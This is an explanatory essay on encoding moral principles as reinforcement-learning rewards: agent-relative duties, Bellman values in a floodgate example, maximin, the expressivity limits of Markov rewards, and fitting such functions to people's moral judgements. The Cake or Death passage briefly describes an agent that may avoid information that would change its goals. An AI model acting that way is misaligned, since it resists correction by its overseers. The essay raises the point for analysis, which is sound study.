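Suppose Abe can prevent five people from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. If every broken promise counts as −1 no matter who breaks it, keeping his promise scores −5 and breaking it scores −1, so Abe should break it. Most people who believe in a duty to keep promises think Abe should keep his. A larger penalty doesn't help, as in the version of Transplant with attempted murders.

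The usual solution is agent-relative value, which means different people rank the same outcomes differently. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so in his ranking only his own breach scores −1, and keeping his promise scores 0. A bystander could still prefer one broken promise to five.

Reward functions can easily express agent-relative duties, because the reward $r(s, a)$ depends on the agent's own action. The garbage penalty, for example, applies only when the learner itself throws something at someone. But if a designer trains several agents on the sum of their penalties, the value becomes agent-neutral, and one agent will break its own promise if doing so stops the others from breaking theirs.

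A similar problem arises over time. If Abe can avoid breaking five of his own promises next week by breaking one today, he incurs a smaller total penalty by breaking it. A strict duty would forbid this too, which requires value that is relative to the time of action as well as to the agent. An ordinary return cannot express this because it adds up penalties across time, but removing the forbidden action from the options at each step can.

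#### Options to do more or less than the best

Ordinary morality also permits people to do less than the best. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your moderate pain, while two strangers in similar pain need only one each. Giving the pills away would relieve twice as much pain, but most people think you may keep them. A single reward function can permit both acts only by giving them the same score, and any small extra benefit from either act would then make that act compulsory.

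Some philosophers instead use two rankings and forbid an act only if some alternative scores higher on both. In one version, the first ranking counts only the welfare of others, and the second counts everyone's welfare but multiplies the agent's own by ten. Giving the pills away scores 2 on both rankings, while keeping them scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Neither act scores higher on both, so both are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a multiplier of ten seems arbitrary.

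#### What maximisation cannot capture

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories cannot be restated in this way at all. Brown defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are all and only those with the highest-ranked outcomes. For choices among finitely many options, he proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

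- **Agent neutrality.** Which outcomes are right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is never right in any choice where *x* is available.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone, so that each person can have their own ranking. But no choice depends on how a pair containing Abe compares with a pair containing someone else, so many rankings fit the theory equally well. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are coherent but give each person something different to maximise, so there is no single thing called "the good". This matters for the philosophical debate but much less for a designer, who can give each agent its own reward function.

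The second condition is a problem for theories with several absolute prohibitions, because sometimes every available act breaks at least one of them. In any finite set of options some option has the highest score, so a maximising agent treats at least one as right. Dreier replies that a theory on which every available act can be wrong is implausible. A designer who disagrees could record the penalties separately from the total. The agent would still pick the least bad act, but the record would show that it broke a duty.

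Satisficing theories, which permit any act that is good enough, violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as the best alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of welfare, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cutoff falls to 80 and both are right. Maximising a single ranking cannot produce both results, because the first case requires the option worth 100 to rank above the one worth 80, and the second requires them to rank equally.

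A designer can still build a satisficing agent by keeping welfare as the reward and changing how the agent chooses, so that it may take any action whose value is at least 80% of the highest. But this rule needs a meaningful zero point. If the best available action has a value of −10, the cutoff is −8 and no action qualifies.

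## Computing the value of states and actions

An agent that maximises and one that settles for 80% of the best both need to know what each action is worth. For a single choice, an action is worth its expected reward, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a police robot that sees a hitman aiming a gun at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unharmed, and Hibbard assigns the nine combinations values from 0 to 1. With the probabilities in the example, shooting at the hitman is worth 0.764 and not shooting 0.36, so the robot shoots.

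These values count the hitman's life only a quarter as much as the victim's. If the two lives counted equally, not shooting would have a higher value than shooting, 0.60 compared with 0.55. Not shooting becomes the better action once the hitman's life counts about 88% as much as the victim's.

### Working backwards from the end

When one choice leads to another, an action's value also depends on what the agent will do later. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, takes this into account:

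$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The asterisks mark values under an optimal policy. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, and a state is worth as much as its best available action. Hibbard compares this to a chess game in which the agent picks its best move and the environment replies at random, with known probabilities.

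The equation defines each value in terms of later values. If the problem has a last step, backward induction starts there, because an action at that step is worth only its own reward. It finds the best last action in each state, uses that action's value to evaluate the actions one step earlier, and continues back to the first step. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, this takes 400 calculations, although there are $2^{200}$ possible policies. If the problem has no last step, one can start from arbitrary values and apply the equation repeatedly. The values converge on the correct ones as long as the discount factor is below 1.

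Both methods are forms of dynamic programming, which Bellman developed in the 1950s. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

Suppose an agent controls a floodgate. Water is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it towards Dana, who is otherwise safe. Everyone the flood misses has a welfare of 10, and everyone it hits has 0. Diverting the water now floods Dana and saves the five with probability 0.9. If the agent waits, the flood subsides with probability 0.3, and all six are safe. Otherwise, the agent has to choose again. It can divert the water late, which floods Dana and saves the five with probability 0.5, or it can hold, which leaves only Dana safe.

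Assume for now that the reward is undiscounted total welfare. Backward induction starts with the late choice. Diverting late is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 and holding is worth 10, so the agent would divert. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 25 = 35.5. Diverting now is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the agent diverts now. If the agent were certain to hold later, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25.

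| Policy | Dana's expected welfare | Expected welfare of each of the five | Expected total | Lowest expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert now | 0 | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| Wait, then divert | 3 | 6.5 | 35.5 | 3 |
| Wait, then hold | 10 | 3 | 25 | 3 |

### Learning the values by trial

Backward induction requires the transition probabilities. An agent that does not know how often a diversion works can estimate action values from experience instead. In Q-learning, a method due to Christopher Watkins, the agent keeps an estimate *Q* for every action in every state and corrects it after each step:

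$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The part in brackets is the gap between what the agent just experienced and what it expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1. In a simulated flood, the agent diverts the water now and saves the five, which earns 50. Its estimate for diverting now rises to 5, then to 9.5 after another success, and eventually hovers around 45. The value of waiting takes longer to learn because it depends on the estimates for the late choice. The first time the agent waits and the water keeps rising, those estimates are still 0, so the estimate for waiting stays at 0. One successful late diversion raises the estimate for diverting late to 5. The next time the agent waits and the water keeps rising, the estimate for waiting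 rises to 0.5. If the agent keeps trying every action and gradually lowers α, its estimates converge on the values that backward induction would give.

Estimating these values by trial is a problem because each trial is a flood. If a diversion saves either all five people or none, the agent needs about 40 trials of each policy before the gap between 45 and 35.5 is twice its standard error. The policy of diverting now floods Dana in all 40 of its trials. Hibbard makes the same point about the hitman, and concludes that an AI system without the experience to estimate probabilities should not make serious decisions.

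Designers therefore usually train such agents in simulations, but the learned values are only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulated floodgate worked 90% of the time even when used late, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5, and the agent would learn to wait, even though waiting is worth 35.5 in the real flood.

### Penalties, discounting and maximin

Suppose the designer thinks that flooding Dana is wrong in itself, whatever it achieves, and subtracts a penalty *c* whenever the agent diverts the water. Diverting now is then worth 45 − *c*. Waiting and then diverting is worth 35.5 − 0.7*c*, because there is a 30% chance that the agent never has to divert. Waiting and then holding is still worth 25. The results depend on the size of the penalty:

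- If *c* is below 15, the agent diverts now, and it would also divert late.
- If *c* is between 15 and 20, the agent diverts now but would not divert late.
- If *c* is above 20, the agent never diverts.

There is less reason for a late diversion because it saves the five only half the time. This explains the middle range, which may look inconsistent because the agent would do the same thing to Dana and receive the same penalty both times.

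With *n* people at risk instead of five, the agent never diverts if *c* is above 6*n* − 10, which is 290 for fifty people. A penalty of 25 therefore protects Dana when five others are at risk but not when six are. A designer who chose 25 because it gave the right answer for five people probably did not intend this.

Discounting can also reverse the verdict. Waiting delays the outcome by one step, so the agent multiplies its value by γ, and the upper threshold becomes 45 − 25γ. With a penalty of 21, an agent that does not discount waits and then holds, because waiting is worth 25 and flooding is worth 24. An agent with γ = 0.9 floods Dana, because waiting is now worth only 22.5. If a step lasts an hour, this seems hard to justify, since a life is not worth 10% less for being saved an hour later. A short problem with a definite end does not mathematically require discounting either, so the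 designer can set γ to 1.

Under maximin, by contrast, the agent should wait, because the lowest expected welfare is 0 if it diverts now and 3 if it waits, whatever it does later. Non-linear formulas such as maximin can be applied in two ways under uncertainty, as *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains. One can calculate each person's expected welfare and take the lowest, or find the lowest welfare in each possible outcome and calculate the expected value of that minimum. In this case, both methods give 0 for diverting now and 3 for waiting.

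The minimum of expectations and the expected minimum rank lotteries differently. Suppose the agent diverts now with probability 7/16 and otherwise waits and then holds. All six people then have an expected welfare of 5.625, so by the minimum of expectations this lottery is better than any policy in the table. The expected minimum is only 9/16 × 3 = 1.69, because someone still ends up with nothing unless the agent waits and the flood subsides. Mertens and colleagues recommend averaging first when a policy will run many times and people will experience the average, and applying the formula first when people will go through it once, as with a medical treatment. This suggests using the expected minimum for a single flood. Someone who agrees with Diamond that a fair chance has value of its own would prefer the lottery.

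Backward induction also fails for the minimum of expectations. Suppose the lottery selects waiting and the water keeps rising. The agent had planned to hold at this point, which would leave the five with nothing. Diverting with probability 2/3 would give everyone an expected welfare of 3.33, so an agent that reapplies the principle now will abandon its plan. This cannot happen with total welfare, because the rest of an optimal plan then always remains optimal.

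### What the numbers mean morally

Knoks and Slavkovik connect these calculated values to what the agent ought to do by treating reward as goodness and the acts in an optimal policy as right. They base this on a distinction between evaluative words, such as "good" and "better", and deontic words, such as "right" and "forbidden". Goodness comes in degrees and an act can be neither good nor bad, but every act is either right or wrong. Rewards also come in degrees, so they cannot represent rightness. A reward is most like goodness in a particular respect, as when a run is good for someone's health but may be bad in other ways.

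With a penalty of 18, for example, diverting the water now is right because it is worth 27, compared with 25 for waiting. Diverting it late is wrong because it is worth 7, compared with 10 for holding. The late diversion has a positive value, so an act can be good by this measure and still be wrong.

This account makes rightness depend on the probabilities in the model. If the flood had more than a 57% chance of subsiding, waiting would maximise total welfare and diverting now would be wrong. Philosophers distinguish what is right given the facts from what is right given the evidence, and an optimal policy can only identify what is right given the evidence. Rightness may also depend on tiny differences in value. Raising the penalty from 19.9 to 20.1 changes diverting now from right to wrong, though its value hardly changes, so it seems sensible to report the gap in value between the best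 two actions along with the verdict.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) is more sceptical about the numbers themselves. It argues that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Rewards have meaning only through the preferences they express, and different numbers can express the same preferences. Multiplying every number in the flood example by 10 would change no decision. This is true of rewards in general, but a moral reward function can start from quantities that already mean something. If 10 stands for a measured amount of welfare, then 45 is an expected amount of welfare. Once the designer subtracts a penalty of 18 for wrongdoing, the resulting 27 is no longer an amount of any one thing, and "goodness in one respect" no longer describes it well.

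Knoks and Slavkovik also insist on keeping morality separate from the agent's own goals. In one of the Pac-Man experiments, the supposedly ethical rewards combined points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. They argue that this mixture provides no moral standard for judging the agent's behaviour right or wrong. A designer can largely avoid this problem by storing the moral rewards separately, even if the agent learns from the sum of both kinds.

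### Cake or Death

Unlike the agent at the floodgate, which does not know what will happen, the agent in Cake or Death does not know what is right. Stuart Armstrong devised the problem to show what can go wrong when an agent maximises a mixture of possible moral functions, weighted by how likely each is to be the true one. The mixture changes as the agent learns, so the agent may avoid information that would change its goals.

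*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the true moral function as a hidden fact about the environment, so that the agent's objective stays the same and only its beliefs change. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must infer the current state from what it observes.

Baking earns 1 and killing earns 3, each only if it is right, so at even odds the agent does best to ask first. Abel and colleagues call this sensible, but Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a policy can be sensible without being moral. Asking maximises the expected reward, but whether a policy is moral depends on the true moral function. If baking is right, then baking at once is as good morally as asking first. A fair reply is that the agent cannot tell which state it is in, and only asking leads to the right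 act in both.

The payoffs seem a more serious problem. If the agent could not ask, it would kill whenever it thought there was more than a 25% chance that killing was right. Even when it can ask, asking delays the reward by one step and is therefore worth 2γ, while killing at once is worth 1.5, so an agent with a discount factor below 0.75 kills without asking. This happens partly because the reward function treats killing wrongly as no worse than baking a cake wrongly. If the agent lost more than 2 points for killing wrongly, baking would have a higher expected value than killing at even odds.

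In their other example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. In a fire, the short route may destroy the robot, while the long route may take too long to save the object. The robot does not know which of the two the person values more, and asking reduces its reward by 0.5. According to Abel and colleagues, the long route is worth 5.7 in a fire. The short route is worth 6.5 if the person values the object more and −11 if the person values the robot more. They conclude that the robot should ask.

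But at even odds, asking is worth (5.7 + 6.5)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking, so the robot should ask only if it is at least 62.5% confident that the person values the object more. The general idea is still useful, because the agent weighs the value of information against the penalty for getting it. Abel and colleagues point out that it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. This is reassuring only if the reward function already penalizes the experiments heavily enough.

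### What one reward per step cannot express

According to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Whether this is true of moral goals depends partly on which facts can affect the reward. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state).

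A reward based only on the current applicant and decision cannot express the principle that officials should treat like cases alike. If an official sees two similar applicants in turn and can be strict or lenient with each, the principle permits being strict with both or lenient with both, but not treating them differently. The two consistent policies together contain each possible decision for each applicant once, as do the two inconsistent policies, so the values of each pair add up to the same total. The consistent policies therefore cannot both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

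*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a case with the same structure to prove that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. Another such task is to keep moving in one direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward function for a given environment or reports that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more. A principle that permits several very different ways of acting may therefore be especially hard to write as a reward.

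In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything that has happened up to some point. If the discount factor can vary between transitions, a Markov reward can express these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They have also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

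| Axiom | What it requires | A moral view that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries are comparable | Justice and mercy are sometimes incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | "Better than" can go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change their order | A fair chance has value of its own |
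| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Some duties have lexical priority |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on the event | Promises create duties |

Only the last axiom is new, and promises are an example of what it excludes. Suppose that when you have promised nothing, having dinner with a friend is exactly as good as staying at home, so the difference in value is 0. If you promise to go, going becomes better, but multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

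The independence axiom rules out some fairness requirements. Suppose the agent at the floodgate has to maximise total welfare while giving Dana an expected welfare of at least 5. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin between diverting now and waiting to hold, for an expected total of 35. The only policy in the table that meets the requirement without a coin toss has a total of 25. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that when a goal includes a constraint, the best policies may all be randomised. Under a single reward, a coin toss is worth the average of its two options, so it can never be better than both.

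Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study when a designer can replace several rewards, such as one for each person, with a single reward. They prove that this works only if the rule for combining the rewards amounts to a weighted sum, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. A single reward cannot replace them under maximin or lexical priority except in trivial cases, such as when the same person is worst off under every policy.

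This result applies when a single reward must rank all policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate require. If only the best policy matters, a designer can often find a reward that works. For example, a penalty of 25 makes the agent at the floodgate wait and then hold, which is one of the policies in the table that maximin favours. Skalse and Abate argue that the order of the other policies matters too, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. With this penalty, diverting now is worth 20 and waiting to divert is worth 18, but maximin ranks them in the opposite order. An agent that learned imperfectly could therefore end up with the policy that maximin ranks last.

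They find similar limits for other principles. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the usual formulas for caution about the total return. This is a problem for prioritarians who care about whole lives. Someone with a welfare of 8 on each of two days has the same lifetime welfare as someone with 16 on one day and 0 on the other, but adding up square roots day by day gives 5.66 for the first person and 4 for the second.

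Other principles, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what could happen rather than what does. For any given environment, an ordinary reward can express such a principle, but no single reward can do so in every environment. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also depends on what could happen, so their agent needs a model of the world before it can calculate any rewards.

### Remedies

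The most common remedy is to record more of the past in the state, as a designer has to do with promises. The reward can then penalise the official for treating the second applicant differently from the first. This makes the problem much larger, since recording 20 yes-or-no facts about the past multiplies the number of states by about a million. Recording what each person has received so far also lets the reward express the expected minimum, because the agent can receive the minimum as a reward at the end. It does not help with the minimum of expectations, which depends on outcomes that never happened.

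Designers can also keep several rewards instead of one. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome this, because separate rewards can represent different kinds of moral reasons. In one method they discuss, the agent maximises the most important reward first, then the next, and so on in a fixed order. They object that the order of importance changes from case to case. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but some other promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child. They also object that the method lists the agent's own achievement among its ethical values and may rank it above some of the others.

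If a smooth formula combines the rewards, an agent can learn to maximise that formula directly. Skalse and Abate suggest doing this with a softened version of the minimum, by calculating how small changes in the policy would affect the combined score and adjusting the policy to raise it. This method does not need a single reward per step, but the designer still has to decide when to apply the formula.

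Mertens and colleagues show that measuring harm over a single timescale may not be enough. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day on the worst task, while the other two would absorb 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply around 25 units in a day and around 400 in a month. Giving the most skilled worker the worst task every day keeps everyone's average daily dose below 25, but exposes that worker to about 525 units in a 30-day month. Rotating the task lowers that total but pushes someone else above 25 on the day of the swap. A responsible employer would have to consider exposure over a day, a month and several months, and Mertens and colleagues found no existing method that optimises for all of these at once.

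## Measuring how well calculated values match people's judgements

Once a designer can compute which acts a principle favours, they compare the results with what people judge right. This requires a set of cases, people's judgements of the options in each case, the reward function's values for the same options, and a score for how well the judgements and values match.

For example, Oftedal and colleagues surveyed nurses, of whom 92% approved of turning the switch, 87% of turning it in the looped version, 49% of pushing the man and 24% of the vaccine trial. A function that counts only lives saved scores acting higher than not acting in all four cases.

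### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the share of people's choices that the function matches. The life-counting function matches the majority in two of the four cases and 63% of the individual answers. No function that gives one answer per case could match more than 76.5% of the individual answers, because the nurses disagreed. Its score of 63% is therefore about halfway between tossing a coin and the best possible result.

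A high share can also mean little. If people call 90 of 100 acts wrong, a function that condemns everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose people and a function each call 80 of 100 acts wrong. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the acts. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A function that calls every act wrong has a kappa of 0.

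Rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical orderings and −1 for opposite ones. The life-counting function ranks the vaccine trial first, because it could save thousands, and ties the three trolley cases. The nurses approved of the trial least, so the rank correlation is −0.77. Adding a penalty for pushing people raises it to −0.32. On the trolley cases alone, the correlation with the penalty is 0.87, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

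These scores ignore how much better one option is than another. Choice models use this information by assuming that people pick better options more often, but not always. In the most common one, the logit model, the probability of choosing option *a* is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/\lambda}}$$

where *u* is the function's value for an option and λ (lambda) is the amount of noise. If one of two options is 10 points better, people choose it 99% of the time when λ = 2 and 73% of the time when λ = 10.

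The score for such a model is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. Values closer to zero are better. Suppose a function favours the option that people chose in 8 of 10 cases. If the model gave the favoured option a probability of 80% each time, the log-likelihood is −5.0. If it gave 99%, the log-likelihood is −9.3, because the model gave people's choices in the other two cases a probability of only 1%. This is worse than the −6.9 from giving each option 50%. Fitting a model means finding the parameters that give the highest log-likelihood.

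### Universalisation in games played for money

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, used this method to test whether universalisation helps to explain what people do. They had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 two-player games, six each of three types:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The second player sees the first player's move before choosing.
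- **Trust game.** The first player can decline to invest, which gives both players the same small payoff. If the first player invests, the second either gives back, so that both earn more, or keeps most of the money.
- **Ultimatum game.** The first player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the second can reject an unequal one, which leaves both with little.

Everyone stated what they would do in both roles and what they expected others to do. Their earnings depended on their choices in one randomly selected game and on the accuracy of their expectations in another.

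Simpler games would not have worked. In an earlier draft with the same title, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) consider a person who can give money to someone else, with each euro multiplied by *m* before the other person receives it. A universalising player gives everything if κ, the weight on universalisation, is greater than 1/*m*. An altruist does the same if their concern for the other person, relative to concern for themselves, is greater than 1/*m*, so no amount of data from this game could distinguish the two motives.

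A trust game can distinguish players who care only about actual payoffs from players who also universalise. Suppose both players get 30 points if the first doesn't invest. If the first does invest, the second can give back, which leaves both with *R* points, or keep the money, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. Consider a first player who is sure that the other will keep the money, but who would give back in the other role. If this player cares only about actual payoffs, *R* makes no difference, because they don't expect to receive it. A universalising player also considers what would happen if both invested and gave back. Without envy, such a player invests at *R* = 50 if κ is above 1/3, and at *R* = 70 if κ is above 1/5.

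Van Leeuwen and Alger predicted how several pure types would play each game. Comparing their predictions with the choices of all 136 people gives these shares of matching choices:

| Type | Prisoner's Dilemmas | Trust games | Ultimatum games | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 71% | 64% | 70% | 69% |
| Envy: dislikes being behind | 77% | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| Universalisation, κ = 0.2 | 58% | 59% | 70% | 62% |
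| Strong altruism | 32% | 38% | 71% | 45% |
| Always predicting the more common choice | 78% | 65% | 73% | 73% |

By this score, self-interest does best and strong altruism fails badly. But self-interest cannot explain why 31% of second players cooperated after the first player had cooperated, while only 6% did so after a defection. If second players were cooperating by mistake, they should have done so less often after the first player cooperated, when the mistake lost them more points (23 on average, compared with 11).

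A formula with several motives can capture this pattern. Van Leeuwen and Alger used

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff}] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{amount behind}] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{amount ahead}] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff if both act alike}]$$

where α measures envy and β guilt. According to Lu and colleagues, who compare these results with a language model's choices, the estimates for people as a group are 0.16 for envy, 0.24 for guilt and 0.10 for universalisation, with noise of 7.19.

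Suppose someone with these weights plays the trust game above once in each role, invests, and is sure that the other player will invest too. With *R* = 70, giving back loses them 20 points, which count as 18 at a weight of 0.9. Removing their 80-point lead is worth 19.2 and universalisation adds 4, so giving back scores 5.2 higher than keeping. With *R* = 50, the weighted loss is 36, removing the lead is still worth 19.2, and universalisation adds nothing, so keeping scores 16.8 higher. In the experiment, 40% of second players gave back in the first game and 18% in the second. The formula correctly predicts the direction of this difference, though most people kept the money in both games.

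Van Leeuwen and Alger also fitted the formula to each person separately. The averages were 0.16 for envy, 0.15 for guilt and 0.13 for universalisation, but individuals varied widely, with κ ranging from −0.16 to 0.72. These figures exclude 24 of the 136 participants because their estimates were implausibly large, which suggests that the formula did not describe their choices well. Excluding them makes the formula look better than it is, although the results for all 136 were similar but noisier.

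The estimate for guilt depends on an assumption about risk. The 2023 version treats people as indifferent to risk. The 2021 draft used the same choices but allowed for risk aversion, which most participants had shown in a separate task. Average guilt then became −0.14, meaning that people enjoyed being ahead, and average universalisation rose to 0.24. The evidence for universalisation holds under both assumptions, but whether people feel guilty about being ahead is much less clear. In the draft, formulas that included universalisation also predicted new choices better than those without it. The published version (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) describes the group as two or three types of people who all universalise to some degree.

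### Separating moral judgement from self-interest

People who keep the money in a trust game may still think that keeping it is wrong. A choice reflects both moral judgement and self-interest, so a moral reward function could predict choices poorly and still match people's judgements.

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, propose a formula that separates the two:

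$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \mu_i P_i(a)$$

Here $v_i(\pi_i(a))$ is the value that person *i* places on their own payoff from action *a*. $P_i(a)$, the personal norm, is how right they think the action is, and $\mu_i$ is how much they care about doing what is right. Researchers can measure $P_i$ by asking people to rate each action, then estimate the average $\mu_i$ from how well the ratings predict choices. For example, someone who would lose 5 points by sharing and rates sharing 2 points higher than keeping will share if $\mu_i$ is above 2.5.

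The personal norm helps to explain results that no formula based only on payoffs can. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews several of them. In one experiment, people with $10 could give up to $5 of it to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Giving $2.50 had the same effect on both people's money as before, so a payoff formula cannot explain why fewer people chose it.

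Experiments on lying give similar results. If a lie would benefit the liar and the listener equally, formulas based on payoffs predict that everyone will tell it, but many people tell the truth. A penalty for lying, like those in the section on duties, would fit this behaviour better than any welfare function.

The ratings $P_i$ are probably more useful than the choices for testing a moral reward function. But Capraro and Perc's formula takes the moral ratings as given, so it does not itself test a moral principle. It also cannot predict what people will do in a new case until someone asks them what they think is right. Capraro and Perc acknowledge that researchers need a way to estimate these ratings without asking people, and suggest that the emotional tone of the instructions might help.

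### Whose lives to save

Other studies avoid self-interested answers by asking about people the respondent will never meet. The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Each option kills a different group of passengers or pedestrians. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million answers.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) described the characters by features such as "old", "female" and "doctor". The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the features of those who survive, and a logit model turns the difference in value between the two outcomes into a probability of swerving. For example, if the only difference is that one outcome saves a child and the other an adult, and the child is worth 0.5 more, the model gives a 62%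 chance of saving the child.

They used data from 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 scenarios. They fitted the weights to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Eight answers are too few to determine one person's weights for 18 features, so their model assumes that people in the same group have similar weights and uses everyone's answers to improve the estimate for each person. It predicted answers more accurately than a model that treated each person separately and models that gave everyone the same weights. Its predictions improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people.

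Response times, which played no part in fitting the model, provided a further check. Among 1,727 American respondents, answers took longer when the model gave the two options similar probabilities. This is some evidence that the weights reflect how people weigh the options.

The study supports a way of describing moral judgements more than any particular principle. Respondents' answers determined the weights, so the model could also have fitted people who valued only doctors. Kim and colleagues did not test "save the most lives", which would require giving every human life the same weight and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. In a weighted sum, adding the same 100 people to both sides also doesn't change the difference between them, so saving 102 people instead of 101 is as compelling as saving two instead of one, which seems doubtful.

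### When people may jump a queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, come closer to comparing principles. They recruited 407 people through an online marketplace for paid tasks and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person judged scenarios, from a set of 25, about jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. In one, a customer has dropped a spoon and wants another. People also estimated how the act would affect the person jumping the queue and those waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

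A rule against ever jumping the queue fails because it implies that nobody would approve of jumping in any scenario. A refined rule allows jumping only for people who do not want the main service. At the deli, this would let someone interrupt to ask about a catering order for next week, but would not let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the line. The refined rule failed to explain how much approval varied among the scenarios.

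The estimate about everyone doing the same had the strongest correlation with people's verdicts. This fits the results of *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), which turned universalisation into a computational model and tested its numerical predictions. Effects on the people waiting also mattered, but the benefit to the queue-jumper had no clear influence. This is evidence against total welfare as a description of these judgements, since a utilitarian would count that benefit like anyone else's.

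Awad and colleagues take the range of approval as a first hint that people were not following a simple rule. But if each person followed a strict rule and the rules differed, average approval would vary in the same way. The same people also supplied both the estimates and the verdicts, so the correlations could have arisen because people who disapproved of an act exaggerated the harm it would do. Asking one group for estimates and another for verdicts would help rule this out.

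### Errors in the intuition data

Even a correct account of people's moral views can score badly if their answers are unreliable, and it is well documented that wording affects answers. Capraro and colleagues describe a game in which one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. People chose the larger total more often when the options were labelled "more generous" and "less generous" than when they were labelled "more fair" and "less fair".

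Suppose 70% of people choose the larger total when a choice has one label, and 40% do when the same choice has another. A function based on outcomes must give the same verdict under both labels, so it can match at most 55% of the answers on average. A researcher who used only the first label would report a 70% match. Testing several wordings at least reveals the problem. However, some effects of wording are uncertain. In some experiments, people were more generous when the instructions presented the same decision as taking money instead of giving it, but several other experiments did not reproduce this.

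The order of questions can also affect people's answers. Awad and colleagues asked half their participants for verdicts first and the other half for estimates first, and found no significant difference in any scenario. This is evidence against large effects, but only about 50 people saw each scenario in each order. If opinion was evenly split, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

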